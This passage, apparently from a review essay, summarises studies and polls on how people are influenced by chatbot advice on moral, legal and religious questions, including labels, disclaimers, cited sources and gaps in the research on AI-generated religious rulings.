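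Most participants did not notice the influence. Eighty percent said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but only 67% thought the same of other people. The judgments participants said they would have made on their own depended on which answer they had read, so they could not all have been right about themselves.

One weakness is that the researchers analysed only 767 of the 1,851 Americans they recruited, keeping those who could later say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this from the start, and it means that the people influenced by ChatGPT had noticed the label. But the results therefore describe attentive readers, who may react differently from those who skim.

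Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people in total and found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, with some exceptions, particularly for decisions based on negative emotions. People who worry a lot about making the wrong decision were more easily influenced by either source, regardless of how much they trusted AI. If that holds for religious questions, the most anxious believers, who ask about every doubtful prayer, may be the most likely to follow a chatbot, even if they say they distrust it.

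ChatGPT's advice can also change when its maker updates the model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that its answers to the same two puzzles became more favourable to sacrificing one person from one version to the next. A religious organisation that replaces the model behind its chatbot should therefore repeat its tests, even on questions where the library of texts has not changed.

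### What believers say and do

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two American surveys from 2025 in which people who prayed and attended services more often also tended to ask chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlation was 0.31 among 348 people in March and 0.33 among 347 in September, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one.

The main reason seems to be that religious people ask everyone for advice more often. This habit accounted for roughly 70% of the connection in the first survey and 45% in the second. The belief that chatbots are trusted moral authorities accounted for a little over a fifth in both. General respect for authority explained nothing further once the researchers took the other factors into account. Each survey was taken at a single moment, so these shares do not establish causation. People who tend to give high answers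 to any "how often" question would also produce some of the pattern.

In the September survey, the connection between religious practice and asking a chatbot was stronger among people who had easier access to other, non-religious sources of moral advice. This gives little support to defenders of religious chatbots, who say the chatbots serve people with nobody else to ask, though the survey does not show whether respondents could reach a priest or an imam.

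Thinking about God may make people more willing to rely on a machine. Duke Fuqua's *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* describes experiments in which researchers prompted half the participants to think about God, for example by playing religious music in a dentist's waiting room. Those participants relied more on AI recommendations about matters such as dental treatment and financial products. Nobody in these experiments asked for a ruling, but the finding raises concerns about chatbots that greet users as Jesus or Krishna, since the greeting also prompts users to think about God.

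Opinion polls have had similar results. In a November 2025 poll of 1,514 American adults by the Barna Group, a Christian research firm, 30% agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, as did 34% of practising Christians, according to Christianity Daily's *American Christians Say AI Spiritual Advice Is as Trustworthy*. Barna's research partner, Gloo, sells technology to churches and so has an interest in the result. Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth* reports that 54% of the Christians surveyed would trust AI's advice on finding meaning or purpose.

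The study closest to a test of religious rulings compared answers from AI and Islamic scholars. OwnYourAI's *Blind Faith?*, a consultancy's summary of the study, reports that Muslim users said they distrusted AI for religious guidance but preferred its answers 81.3% of the time when they did not know the author. Scholars found inaccuracies and missing context that the users had overlooked. The scholars' answers almost always cited religious texts, while the AI answers rarely did. The exact percentage deserves little weight because the summary gives no sample size and the consultancy sells AI services, but the pattern matches the legal experiments.

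### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things. Jackson and colleagues asked worshippers about the speaker, and people give a machine low ratings for belief and for being a role model. Schneiders and Krügel asked about the advice, which readers can find sensible whoever wrote it. The online sermon experiment showed both patterns, with a large drop in the author's credibility and a much smaller drop in the reader's commitment.

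The machine's role also matters. A preacher's job requires sincerity, which a machine visibly lacks, while few people care whether someone advising them about a fence is sincere. A ruling falls between the two, because the questioner wants both a correct answer and someone entitled to give it. An anxious user at midnight may care mainly about the answer, and in that case the legal and moral experiments are the better guide to whether they will defer.

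Timing may also explain some of the difference, since Jackson and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT's release, using robots that recited fixed texts. People who have since spent years asking chatbots for help may be less put off by a machine in a religious role, but nobody appears to have repeated the temple studies to test this.

### Personas, labels and citations

In Singapore, the robot lowered visitors' opinion of the temple as well as the preacher, which gives religious institutions their own reason to avoid priestly machines. The larger danger for users is a chatbot that speaks convincingly as a priest, because it leads them to forget the label identifying it as a machine. They are then more like the readers who did not know who had written the legal advice.

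Telling people that they were reading a machine's answer did not make them discount legal advice and made little difference to the influence of moral advice. Disclosure is honest, but developers should not count on it as a safeguard. Krügel and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suggest that chatbots decline to take moral positions or give the arguments on both sides. They admit that a chatbot may not recognise a moral question phrased in everyday terms.

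A disclaimer goes further than a label by warning that an answer may be wrong. There is little evidence on whether disclaimers work for rulings. Schneiders and colleagues point out that people rarely read online terms and conditions, and that in August 2024 ChatGPT's whole warning was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Makers of religious apps often write longer disclaimers. A conference paper, *From Virtual Ifta’ to AI Islam* (2026), argues that the disclaimers on apps that generate fatwas show that the makers are reluctant to treat the output as a real fatwa. This doesn't show whether users are reluctant too, and New York's notice on its MyCity chatbot came with no evidence about users either.

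Even less is known about whether people open the sources that a chatbot cites. *A Human Centered Evaluation of AI Generated Guidance* surveyed 572 people in Saudi Arabia about AI religious guidance, but surveys rely on what people say about their habits, and respondents may overstate how carefully they check. The court cases are discouraging, because lawyers often did not check sources despite a professional duty to do so. Kadous and colleagues name transparent citation as one way Ansari is meant to keep its users' trust, and its operators could count how often anyone follows a link. Until somebody publishes such figures, it would be safer for chatbots to print the cited passage next to the claim, so that users can check it without opening the source.

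### What nobody has tested

Almost no participants in these experiments were asking about their own problems. They considered a stranger's fence dispute or imagined a runaway trolley, and none risked losing a marriage or committing what they believed was a sin. They also read finished texts, whereas a real user can argue with a chatbot and rephrase the question until they get an answer they like, as Steven Schwartz did in *Mata*. Real stakes might make people more careful, or more tempted by a quick, confident answer.

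The samples also match the cases poorly. Muslims and Jews have the most developed traditions of asking for rulings, but each of Zheng's two surveys included only four Muslims and four Jews. The temple studies included Buddhist and Taoist visitors but gave them no advice to follow.

Researchers could not ethically give believers false rulings to see who obeys, but a fatwa office or a rabbinical organisation could run a useful experiment with correct answers. It could randomly attach a scholar's name, a chatbot's name or a warning to each answer, then ask people a month later what they did and whether they had consulted anyone else. The Open University of Israel's *Between the Visible* describes a planned study on part of this topic. It will examine whether Arab citizens of Israel notice when a chatbot uses caring phrases without taking responsibility, whether accuracy can make up for that,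 and which groups are most likely to use AI in place of a fatwa institution.
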